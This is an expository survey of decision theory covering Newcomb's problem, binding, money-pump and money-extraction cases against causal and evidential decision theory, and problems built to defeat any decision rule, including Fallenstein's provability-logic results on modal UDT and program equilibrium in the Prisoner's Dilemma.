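Yudkowsky rejects this defence in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, insisting that rational agents should win. He doesn't accept that the predictor rewards irrationality, since it responds only to choices and not to the reasoning behind them. He thinks you may envy other people's genes, but if you envy only their choice, you should make that choice yourself. In his example, your daughter has a disease that kills 90 per cent of patients. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20 per cent chance of curing her, and the other box may hold one with a 95 per cent chance. He suggests that a parent would very much want to find that taking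 one box was reasonable. He would even give up Bayesian reasoning if it systematically earned less than an alternative solely because of the choices it led to.

This standard doesn't settle the dispute, because Rachel can say that, once the boxes were filled, she won everything there was to win.

### When EDT makes people poorer

Lewis regretfully called the debate a standoff. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now put in the million only for people who make whichever choice EDT condemns. The announcement would make that choice very good news, so EDT would recommend it, and the announcement would contradict itself. A predictor can therefore reward a choice that EDT condemns only if people don't expect the reward, whereas two-boxers know in advance that they will probably find an empty box. Lewis concluded that one-boxers can consistently deny that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

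Other philosophers have since looked for cases in which people lose money by following EDT. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses one by Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees play ten games against the Red Sox and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Under CDT, you ignore the prediction and back the Yankees, and on average you are $7 ahead after ten games. Under EDT, you back the Red Sox whatever the prediction, because that bet pays more if you will win and costs less if you will lose, and on average you end up $7 behind.

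Wells thinks this example has a subtle flaw, and offers another in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, though paying looks absurd. There is also a light, controlled by a predictor who foresees whether you will pay. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and you won't pay, and off if it holds the bill and you will pay. Otherwise the predictor tosses another coin to decide.

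Suppose you follow EDT, the predictor is perfect and you see that the light is on. If you pay, the box must contain the cheque, so you gain $3,000. If you don't, the chance of a cheque is two-thirds and you gain about $2,667 on average, so you pay. You also pay if the light is off, because you then lose $3,667 on average, whereas if you didn't pay, the box would certainly hold the bill and you would lose $4,000. Someone who always pays loses $2,000 on average. If you foresee this, you will accept an offer to spend $2,000 on not seeing the light. You then take the box for nothing and lose $1,000 overall on average. Followers of CDT look at the light, take the box for nothing and gain $1,000 on average.

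Ahmed objects that the two kinds of people aren't in the same situation when they decide whether to look, because they have different expectations about what they will do next. Weatherson replies that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers expect an empty box and one-boxers expect a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT is unfair too.

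Weatherson avoids the objection with a game of his own. A coin toss comes up heads or tails, and you see the result. You then announce "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted your policy, but hasn't seen the coin, guesses how it landed. If your announcement doesn't help, the demon guesses at random. You receive:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
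| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "up". After tails, someone following EDT says "down". They reason that if they say "down", the demon will have expected it and will guess correctly, which pays 44. If they say "up", the demon will have expected "up" whatever the coin showed and will guess at random, which pays 34 on average. Saying "up" after heads and "down" after tails averages 42, because the demon always knows how the coin landed. Always saying "up" averages 127, because after heads the demon guesses wrong half the time, which pays the player 400. Gallow's version of CDT recommends always saying "up".

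If the prize of 400 were less than 60, EDT would do better than Gallow's theory. Yet the theories differ only on what to do after tails, when that prize can no longer be won. Weatherson concludes that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument favors whichever theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. Followers of EDT can't consistently rely on that standard, since they judge a choice only by what can still happen. He doesn't object to its use by defenders of functional decision theory, who do judge policies from the start. His game also shows that EDT, applied act by act, can fall far short of the optimal policy.

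### Theories that defeat their own aims

Gauthier, McClennen, Kavka and others argue more broadly that the standard theory of rational choice is self-defeating, meaning that people who follow it satisfy their own preferences less well than they would by following some other theory. Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, contrasts this with self-effacement, a milder fault that Parfit identified. A self-effacing theory requires people to make themselves believe another theory if they can, whereas a self-defeating one requires them to act in ways that frustrate the aims it gives them. CDT seems self-effacing rather than self-defeating when an agent uses it to turn itself into a one-boxer before a predictor looks, because that change serves the agent's aims.

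Fumagalli denies that the standard theory is self-defeating. He discusses Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays people for intending to drink something unpleasant, and distinguishes two existing answers. "Globalists" count everything a person gets from start to finish, so they think forming the intention is always rational. "Localists", including Kavka, count only what a person can still get from each choice onwards, so they think nobody can rationally form it.

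Fumagalli agrees with the globalists about what to count, but argues that the answer depends on how much control people have over forming and keeping their intentions. Someone with enough control can rationally intend to drink the toxin and so collect the money. This protects the theory by attributing the problem to the agent's abilities instead. But keeping an intention after the reason for it has gone is much like binding oneself, and an agent who can't do that still gets nothing.

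### Satan's apple

An agent can do badly because it can't bind itself, even if nobody predicts or inspects it. In a puzzle from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The offers speed up, so Eve receives them all within two minutes. Her pleasure from each piece equals its size, and she loses 10 if she is expelled.

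Eve considers the first piece. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more will do no harm. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway, and the extra piece still benefits her. So she is better off by 1/2 if she takes it, whatever she does later. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have got 0 by refusing every piece and almost 1 by stopping after 100.

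Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she wouldn't need to take every one. When there are finitely many options, at least one is best, and any best option must include whatever improves every selection. For example, if your green trousers go better than any others with everything you own, your best outfit includes them. But no selection of apple pieces is best, because Eve can always improve on a finite selection by adding a piece. She can reasonably choose some large finite number of pieces.

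If Eve instead decides about one piece at a time, can't bind herself, and knows that her present choice won't influence later ones, they conclude that she is rationally required to get herself expelled. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will have good reason to take the next one. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every adviser gives the right advice, and Eve has to leave the garden. If adviser 37 believed that the others thought as he did, EDT would give him a reason not to recommend the piece, but Arntzenius and colleagues follow CDT and reject such reasoning.

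They also deny that Eve's sequence of choices could be irrational when each choice is rational. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole sequences would give nobody a reason to act differently. In their view, agents like Eve are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Eve would have to bind herself almost perfectly. Suppose she resolves to stop after a million pieces, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later offer. Because infinitely many offers remain, she is practically certain to give in infinitely many times.

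*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* connects the puzzle with money pumps, which are series of trades in which someone accepts each trade but ends up worse off. Philosophers often use money pumps to argue that circular preferences are irrational. But Eve can be money-pumped too, and nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. If neither binding herself nor a better account of deliberation solves her problem, money pumps don't prove that anyone is irrational.

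### Whether the inability to bind is an excuse

Meacham turns the defence of Eve into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this rule, counterintuitive results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues don't state the rule in these words, but one of them confirmed to Meacham that they meant this. If the rule is correct, the fourth premise describes an ability the agent lacks, which is no criticism of how the agent chooses.

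Followers of EDT can use the Binding Principle to explain why they lose money on the Red Sox, because they could have bound themselves beforehand to back the Yankees. But the principle can't always help followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made its forecast before they were born, they never had a chance to influence it, so they would take both boxes even if they could bind themselves. The principle would therefore strengthen the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT, which is awkward for those who proposed it.

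The Binding Principle would also excuse some strange behaviour. In a story adapted from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. The man is an hour's walk from each city, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so under CDT he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to the other city. He wastes four hours in the desert, knowing from the start that he will. If he could bind himself, he would go straight to one of the cities and rest. So by the Binding Principle, the wasted hours do not count against CDT.

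Meacham objects that telling Eve she would have been fine if she could bind herself is just telling her she would have been fine in a different situation. He compares this with a common defence of CDT, that the man could toss a coin to choose between Damascus and Aleppo. If Death can't predict the coin, this raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. But the theory should also give good advice to someone who has no such coin. Being omniscient would help too, and nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't.

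Meacham does accept a weaker principle. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to blame any particular rule for it. But he thinks some rules can avoid these disasters, and constructs one called committal decision theory. Let P₀ be the agent's initial probabilities, U₀ its initial utilities and π a policy. The agent performs whatever act is prescribed by the policy that maximises

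Σ P₀(w, supposing the agent follows π) × U₀(w), summed over all possible worlds w.

The agent does what it would have committed itself to doing. This rule closely resembles updateless choice, and neither requires willpower or an earlier plan.

No policy is best for Eve, so Meacham allows her to choose one that is merely good enough. But if she can pick a different policy each time, she might take the first piece as part of a policy of taking one, the second as part of a policy of taking two, and so on until she has to leave. The rule must therefore also require her to keep the same policy throughout.

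Meacham also admits that his rule has odd results. Under it, an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best policy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to drink. So although he counts the disasters as faults in standard decision theory, he allows that it might still be the best theory overall. The relevant point for the fourth premise is that an agent with no more power to bind itself than Eve can avoid her fate by choosing differently, so her inability to bind herself can't be the whole explanation for her loss.

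### Paying to play a losing game

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can at least say that they lost nothing, because they leave $1,000 richer. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which this defence isn't available. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer can buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer knows all this. The buyer can't make a random choice that is unpredictable to the seller.

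If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 only when the seller was wrong. On average the buyer gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Under EDT, the buyer makes this calculation and declines. Under CDT, the buyer treats the contents as settled and asks how likely each box is to contain money, before taking its own choice into account. The seller never leaves more than one box empty, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. Buying that box appears to be worth at least

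0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

So the buyer pays $1. It immediately concludes from its own choice that the box is probably empty, and regrets buying it.

CDT's defenders can't answer this by saying that the seller rewards irrationality, because a buyer who declines gets no reward and the CDT buyer could have declined too. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no decision theory can earn the most in every situation, since someone could always pay people just for using a different theory. But such a payment can't make anyone lose money when they are free to decline. A seller who can predict CDT buyers also has a reason to seek them out, whereas nobody profits from setting up Newcomb's problem.

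A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind itself on Monday to decline on Tuesday. Under CDT, it foresees that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. A buyer that used EDT on Monday but knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

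The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the reply defenders of CDT might make that nobody can predict them well enough. If she were right 60 per cent of the time, she could profit by putting in any amount between $2 and $2.50. People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a computer program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer is a program that doesn't randomise, anyone with its source code can predict it exactly.

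A buyer with a coin that the seller couldn't predict would gain $0.50 on average by letting the coin choose a box. But CDT never rates tossing the coin above buying the box that looks best. At most it rates them equally, so a buyer who broke ties alphabetically would still lose money. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, and the CDT buyer would go back to choosing a box without it.

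Another reply is that agents are entitled to see things differently at different times. A CDT agent wants to become a one-boxer before the prediction but not after it, and EDT has a similar inconsistency when the boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in those cases the prediction, or the sight of the money, explains the change of mind. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The only change is that the buyer treats Tuesday's choice as a fact about the world on Monday and as its own to make on Tuesday.

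Some defenders of CDT would change the theory. They could require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by its causal effects once you assume you will make it. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. A buyer who expects to take one box should prefer the other, and a buyer who expects to decline should prefer to buy a box, because both probably contain $3.

Alternatively, a buyer could use CDT to choose a whole policy on Monday and then follow it. This prevents the certain loss, because refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20 for nothing. But it doesn't stop the buyer from taking a box on Tuesday. The prediction was made on Sunday, so on Monday the policy of buying the likelier box still appears to be worth at least $0.50. Binding itself on Monday wouldn't help either, for the same reason. The buyer would have to bind itself before Sunday's prediction,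 when it could still influence what the seller put in the boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in a buyer who considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. Under one distribution the first box is probably empty, and under another the second box is. If the worst chance of finding money is 25 per cent for each box, either purchase has a worst-case expected loss of $0.25, so the buyer declines. In Newcomb's problem the same agent would still take both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. But this agent isn't Bayesian in the usual sense, because it doesn't settle on one probability for each possibility. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their first offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and think its defenders must either change the theory substantially or give up taking both boxes.

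## Decision problems built to defeat any given decision rule

CDT and EDT each lose money in some problems, and no other rule does best in every problem either. One reason is that someone could pay people just for using a different rule. But the result holds even for fair problems, where agents who act alike get the same outcome, because anyone who knows a rule can use it to build a fair problem in which its followers earn less than somebody else.

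### A simulated agent fills the boxes

In 2012, the forum writer drnickbone posted *Problematic Problems for TDT*, about Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). In the post's first problem, a truthful predictor offers the player the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one. Before the player came in, the predictor simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the agent took both.

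A player who follows TDT reasons as in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent runs the same calculation, so if the player takes both boxes, the simulated agent did too and the million isn't there. The player therefore takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. A player who follows CDT or EDT can work this out, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The gap grows with the amount in the transparent box, so if that box held $999,000, the CDT or EDT player would get almost twice as much as the TDT player.

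The problem seems fair because the predictor never examines the player. Anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, including a TDT agent who does so by mistake. By contrast, drnickbone describes an unfair problem in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who runs TDT, whatever they choose.

If the same problem were built around CDT, the simulated agent would take both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and nobody could get more than $1,000. CDT's followers would do as well as anyone, but only because their rule would have emptied the box for everybody. In the discussion under *Identity and quining in UDT*, the post's author draws the same contrast for updateless decision theory (UDT). In a problem built around UDT, its followers get $1,000,000 and followers of a rival theory get $1,001,000. In the problem built around the rival theory, nobody can get more than $1,000.

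Several commenters thought a TDT agent could escape by noticing some trivial difference between itself and the simulation. For example, two TDT programs might be identical except for a line of text that doesn't affect how they run, which reads "Alice" in one and "Bob" in the other. If the predictor simulated Alice, then Alice can't rule out that she is the simulation, so she takes one box. Bob can see that he isn't Alice, so he takes both. But drnickbone worried that programs that tell themselves apart so easily would cooperate only with exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma. One commenter replied that Bob could still cooperate with Alice there, because each program faces a near-copy of itself and their positions are symmetrical. Even if that is right, Bob does worse than Alice in the version where the predictor simulated Bob.

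Earning less than a rival doesn't always mean that a rule recommended the wrong choice. In another version from the comments, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The simulated TDT agent takes one box and the simulated CDT agent takes both, so the opaque box is full half the time. A TDT player averages $500,000 and a CDT player $501,000. But TDT's followers would get only $1,000 if it recommended taking both boxes, since the opaque box would then always be empty. CDT is the rule whose followers would gain from a different recommendation, because they would get $1,000,000 if it told them to take one box.

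### A recipe that works for every rule

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe that doesn't depend on the details of any theory. Call the rule X. A clear box holds $1,000, and the player may take either this box or an opaque one, but not both. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it in this very problem, and holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it. The player knows how the boxes were filled. X must permit at least one choice, so there are three cases:

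| X permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of X gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000, from the opaque box |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000, from the clear box |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000, from the clear box |

In the last case, a follower of X who takes the opaque box with probability q averages (1 − q) × $1,000. Followers who always take the clear box do as well as anyone, but following X doesn't guarantee that choice. Adding a clause to X that settles the choice wouldn't solve the problem, because the recipe can then be applied to the amended rule. If a rule's advice depends on the player's initial probabilities, the person filling the boxes can take those into account too.

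A theory that sometimes permits no option would avoid this kind of defeat. For example, a theory that allows only ratifiable choices permits nothing for the buyer of the $1 boxes, who has no ratifiable option. Skalse doesn't consider such a theory satisfactory, because the buyer still has to do something.

Defenders of CDT in Newcomb's problem usually point out that the players were offered different sums. Rachel, who takes both boxes, can say that Irene was offered a million dollars and she wasn't. A follower of X can't say this here, because a rival who follows a different rule finds the same sums in the same boxes and would get the same amount for the same choice. The person filling the boxes doesn't have to predict the player, only work out what X recommends, which must be possible if people can follow X.

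Skalse considers the reply that the two players still face different problems. Their situations are physically equivalent, meaning the same acts lead to the same results, and experientially equivalent, meaning the players have observed the same things. But if they know which rules they follow, their beliefs differ. For a follower of X, learning that they will choose the opaque box is evidence that it is empty, whereas for someone following a rival rule it is no evidence about the contents. If a fair comparison requires the same beliefs, no rival has outperformed X in one.

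This reply would also rule out much of the debate about Newcomb's problem. Followers of CDT and EDT who know their own theories can predict what they will do and infer what is in the opaque box. The two groups would then also have different beliefs when they chose, so nobody could use their earnings to compare the theories. People who couldn't predict their own choices might still face the same problem, but it would be odd if the comparison worked only for them.

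Another reply is that X gives the right advice when it recommends the clear box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the rival also seems right to take the opaque box, which does hold $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two players face different problems after all.

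For a perfect decision-maker, the money it gets matters more than how X's advice is judged. In the first case, the best policy is to take the opaque box, and any agent with that policy gets $2,000. But if X recommends taking the opaque box, the box will be empty.

### Fallenstein's proof

These problems are circular, because each one contains a rule's answer to that same problem. Some of drnickbone's readers suspected that the simulation would need another simulation inside it, and so on endlessly, or that the problem might have no consistent solution. Benja Fallenstein answered them with provability logic, which studies what a mathematical system can prove about its own proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Kurt Gödel observed in 1933 that provability can be treated as a modal operator, a symbol that works like "necessarily". Here □A means that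 A can be proved from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers.

Fallenstein treats the agent and the universe as programs. The universe runs the agent and returns an outcome. In Newcomb's problem, it runs the agent once to fill the boxes and again to see which boxes the agent takes. The agent can't also run the universe, because then neither program would ever finish. Instead, it has the universe's source code and searches for proofs about it. A decision problem is a universe with the agent left unspecified, and a decision theory is an agent with the universe left unspecified. A theory is called modal if its choice depends on the universe only through statements of the form "PA proves that...", where PA is Peano arithmetic.

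The agent's act then depends on what PA can prove about the outcome, while the outcome depends on the act. A fixed point is an act and an outcome that satisfy both dependencies. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that every modal theory has exactly one fixed point with every such problem, counting equivalent formulas as the same. A theory's act in a problem is therefore always well defined, even if the problem refers to the theory.

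Fairness also gets an exact definition. Write P(a) for the outcome of problem P when the agent is a. The problem is fair if PA proves that

(a does the same as b) → (P(a) is the same as P(b)).

For any modal theory T, Fallenstein builds an "evil" problem. The universe computes what T does in this problem and compares it with what the actual agent does. If the acts match, the agent gets the second-best outcome, and if they differ, it gets the best. T itself therefore always gets the second-best outcome. The problem is fair because T's act in it is a settled fact. If T goes left, any agent that goes left gets the second-best outcome, and any agent that goes right gets the best.

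In later work on the same model, Fallenstein distinguishes two ways of asking whether an agent could have done better: what would have happened if a different agent had been in its place, and what would have happened if this agent had acted differently. In the evil problem, a different agent would have got the best outcome, but T would have got the second-best outcome whatever it did, because the universe would have matched its new act too. This reasoning is close to the defence of X's advice in Skalse's problem.

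### Better axioms and longer calculations

Fallenstein also proved that the modal version of UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get in a fair problem if a true list of the outcome each act leads to is added to its axioms. Such a list exists because a fair problem gives everyone the same outcome for the same act. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that one of its acts would lead there. If it finds one, it performs that act, and otherwise it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it never finds a proof, it performs a default act. It fails in its evil problem because it can't prove which outcome each act leads to, and adding the list lets it find the right proof.

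Fallenstein's follow-up, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, shows that the agent doesn't need to be given the list. In any fair problem, it does at least as well as a given rival as long as its axioms let it prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. Adding one sufficiently strong axiom about the consistency of arithmetic is enough for this.

In the two-act evil problem built around the version of UDT that uses only PA, that agent performs the first act and gets the second-best outcome. A stronger agent also assumes, correctly, that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. This assumption is enough to prove what the weaker agent does, so the stronger agent performs the second act and gets the best outcome. But the stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, and would need a still stronger axiom to get the best outcome there. For every fair problem in this model, some version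 of UDT does as well as possible, but no single version does so in all of them.

This suggests an objection to treating losses on evil problems as failures. A commenter on Fallenstein's proof argued that the victim loses only because its rival thinks for slightly longer. To take both boxes safely in drnickbone's first problem, a CDT agent must work out what the simulated agent does before making its own choice. If the victim were told what the rival does, it could do equally well, so on this view the rival has more information but isn't wiser.

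The same commenter soon found a version that the objection doesn't cover. Suppose the predictor puts in the million if a UDT agent would take one box after hearing that a CDT agent takes both. The UDT player and the simulated agent both get this information, so their choices are still linked. The player takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the CDT agent again gets $1,001,000. In Skalse's problem too, a follower of X may know exactly where the $2,000 is. A perfect decision-maker, which calculates instantly, can therefore still lose out in these problems.

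### Two predictions that no modal theory can satisfy

Fallenstein's positive result covers universes where the outcome depends on what the agent does, but not those where it depends on a prediction of what the agent does. Patrick LaVictoire showed how much this matters with two problems that aren't aimed at any particular decision theory. In both, the agent either presses a button or doesn't. In the first universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent presses the button, and bad otherwise. In the second, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent doesn't press it, and bad otherwise.

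Each problem is easy by itself. An agent that always presses the button gets the good outcome in the first universe, and one that never presses it gets the good outcome in the second. But no modal theory gets the good outcome in both:

1. Suppose that PA were inconsistent. It would then prove every statement, so every "PA proves that..." in the theory would be true in both universes. A modal theory has no other information about where it is, so it would act the same way in both.
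2. PA can reproduce this reasoning. It therefore proves that if PA is inconsistent, the agent acts the same way in both universes.
3. If the agent got the good outcome in both, PA would prove that it presses the button in one universe and not in the other. Together with the previous step, this would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, no modal theory gets both good outcomes.

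The result depends on the restriction to modal theories. A program could compare its universe's source code with the two texts and press the button only when it recognised the first. It would get the good outcome in both universes, and PA could easily prove what it does. The pair is therefore a problem for agents that choose by looking for proofs about the consequences of their acts, but not for every agent.

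*PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a related difficulty with a UDT agent that makes stronger assumptions each time it searches for a proof. Even a predictor with much stronger axioms than PA can't always foresee what this agent does. When the outcome depends on such a prediction, an agent that always performs the same act can do better because it is easy to predict, even though it may not reason at all.

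### Ten boxes and one prize

In every problem built to defeat a named rule, an agent that uses a different rule can collect the money. If the contents of the boxes depend instead on the policy of whoever is playing, possibly no agent can collect it.

The setting comes from *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020). An agent must take exactly one of n closed boxes. A predictor knows the probability that the agent will take each box, but not which one it will take. The predictor goes through the boxes in order and puts a prize in the first one that the agent takes with probability 1/n or less.

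Hoang's first theorem implies that no policy wins more than 1/n of the time. Let p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ be the probabilities that the agent takes each of the n boxes. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or less. The predictor puts the prize in the first such box, box k. The agent wins only if it takes box k, so it wins with probability pₖ, which is at most 1/n.

With ten boxes, the limit is 10 per cent:

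| Policy | Prize is in | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Always take box 1 | Box 2 | 0% |
| Box 1 half the time, the others equally often | Box 2 | 5.6% |
| Box 1 with probability 11%, the others equally often | Box 2 | 9.9% |
| Every box equally often | Box 1 | 10% |
| Box 1 with probability 10%, box 2 with probability 90% | Box 1 | 10% |

If the prize is $1,000,000, the optimal policy therefore earns $100,000 on average. With a thousand boxes it would earn $1,000. An agent that picks every box equally often can work out that the prize is in box 1, and it would get the full million if it could depart from its policy just once without the predictor foreseeing it. An agent with any other policy could also work out where the prize is and get the full million by such a departure. The best act is always to take the box with the prize, but no policy picks that box with a probability above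 10 per cent. So no policy is ratifiable, and a stepwise maximiser that knows its own policy always has a reason to change it.

The constant wish to change comes from the predictor's sharp cut-off, but the 10 per cent limit doesn't need one. Suppose the predictor places the prize at random instead, and gives box i the probability (1 − pᵢ)/9. The agent's chance of winning is then

(1 − Σ pᵢ²)/9,

which is highest when every pᵢ is 0.1, and again comes to 10 per cent. With that policy the prize is equally likely to be in any box, so the agent has nothing to gain by departing from it.

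Hoang states the theorem in terms of what an agent believes about its own decision. The part of the agent that forms beliefs is separate from the part that decides, and it gives every box some probability of being chosen. The predictor has the same information and works out the same probabilities. The agent must then expect, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, to choose a box that it estimates is worse than another. This bound weakens only slightly if the agent is very confident, but not certain, that the predictor has the same information.

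The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, because AIXI's environment can't respond to its policy, but Hoang doesn't think this restriction is realistic. He concludes that choosing the best option by one's own estimate is a property that a decision method may have in some problems, not a procedure that anyone could follow in all of them. He compares this with the "no free lunch" theorems about learning, which suggest that no single property distinguishes the good learning methods.

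### What perfect self-modification can and can't win

In another of drnickbone's problems, the predictor also hides $1,000,000 in one of ten boxes, but bases its choice of box on a simulated TDT agent instead of the player. It puts the prize in the box that this agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. The prize is then in box 1, and a TDT player finds it one time in ten, while a player who doesn't use TDT can always get it by opening box 1.

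Before playing, a TDT agent that could modify itself perfectly would therefore become one that opens box 1 in this problem. The predictor's simulation still follows the old rule, so the prize stays where it is. Similarly, a follower of X in Skalse's problem gets $2,000 instead of $1,000 by switching to the rival rule. Agents that follow TDT or UDT are supposed to have no need to modify themselves, and drnickbone finds it paradoxical that they would want to here. But if a problem is built around a fixed rule, even an agent that has always followed that rule can gain by abandoning it.

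One commenter argued that a TDT agent would not modify itself in drnickbone's first problem, because the simulated agent would make the same change, take both boxes and leave the player with $1,000. This is correct if the simulated agent also gets a chance to modify itself, because the contents of the opaque box then depend on what TDT agents turn themselves into. If the simulation starts with an unmodified agent already facing the boxes, the player can safely modify itself and collect the extra $1,000. An agent that doesn't know which simulation the predictor ran risks losing $999,000 to gain $1,000, so it should modify itself only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the simulated agent had no chance to do the same.

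Self-modification achieves less if the boxes' contents depend on the policy that the player ends up with. Suppose the opaque box in Skalse's problem holds $2,000 only if the player's actual policy gives no probability to taking it. A player who takes it with any probability q above zero finds it empty and averages (1 − q) × $1,000. The optimal policy is to always take the clear box, which earns $1,000 and leaves $2,000 in the opaque one. Even an agent that can install any policy can't get that $2,000.

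| Problem | Best result for an agent that keeps the rule | Best result with perfect self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse's boxes, filled according to a fixed rule that takes the clear box | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Skalse's boxes, filled according to the player's policy | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten boxes, filled according to a fixed rule | $100,000 on average | $1,000,000 |
| Ten boxes, filled according to the player's policy | $100,000 on average | $100,000 on average |

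This doesn't contradict the proof that perfect self-modification secures the best result any policy can earn. In the last row, the agent gets that result, which is $100,000. A stepwise maximiser may need self-modification to get that much, since it would otherwise keep preferring a different box. The $1,000,000 is always in one of the boxes, but no change to the agent can raise its chance of winning above one in ten.

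An agent could do better by changing its policy secretly. If the predictor still thought that the agent chose every box equally often, the agent could switch to always taking box 1 and win every time. The boxes would then depend on a policy the agent no longer had, as if the problem had been built around another agent's rule. Perfect self-modification rules this out because anyone who looks must see the agent's real policy. The same visibility earns the agent the million in Newcomb's problem.

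Some of drnickbone's readers thought it more useful to ask which problems agents will meet than which ones are fair. Problems built around a fixed rule may be rare, since someone has to single out that rule, while opponents who respond to an agent's actual habits are common. One commenter gave the examples of a thief guessing the combination of a safe and guards choosing which escape routes to watch. Suppose a fugitive has ten ways out of a city and the police can block nine. If the police know how likely the fugitive is to take each route, they will leave open the least likely one, and the fugitive will escape at most one time in ten.

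## When several agents can read one another

The fugitive example and the earlier proof that perfect self-modification secures the best result both assumed that others respond to an agent's policy in a fixed way, so each policy had a single value, V(π). If the others are choosing policies too, a policy's value depends on what they choose, and a policy that is best against one opponent may be ruinous against another. But agents that can read each other can also make agreements that would otherwise need a court to enforce.

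### Programs that compare their code

Two ordinary maximisers who play the Prisoner's Dilemma once will both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each by cooperating. As before, a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each player submit a computer program that will choose for them. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Both players can therefore submit this program:

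If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The two texts match, so both players get 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the two programs are a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they will never meet again and have no reputations to protect.

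The players don't need an unusual decision theory to cooperate this way. Submitting a program sets a player's policy before the other program reads it, so the choice of program causes the other program's response. A CDT agent that expected the other player to submit this program would submit it too. But the program has to be binding, or both players would overrule it after the comparison and defect. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

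The same method works in other games. If anyone submits a different program, the others can switch to the actions that limit that player's payoff most. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any result the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure under this punishment.

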